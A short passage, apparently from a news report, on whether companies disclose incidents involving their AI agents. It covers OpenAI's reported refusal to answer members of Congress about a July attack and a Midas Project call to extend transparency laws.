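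Pressure on owners has its own weakness, because a company that fears the consequences of an incident may not disclose it. After the July attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan says it refused to answer. Nolan reports that no US law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. OpenAI is writing a voluntary framework for such disclosures, but Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, wants lawmakers to extend existing transparency laws so that the public learns of future incidents involving any company's agents.
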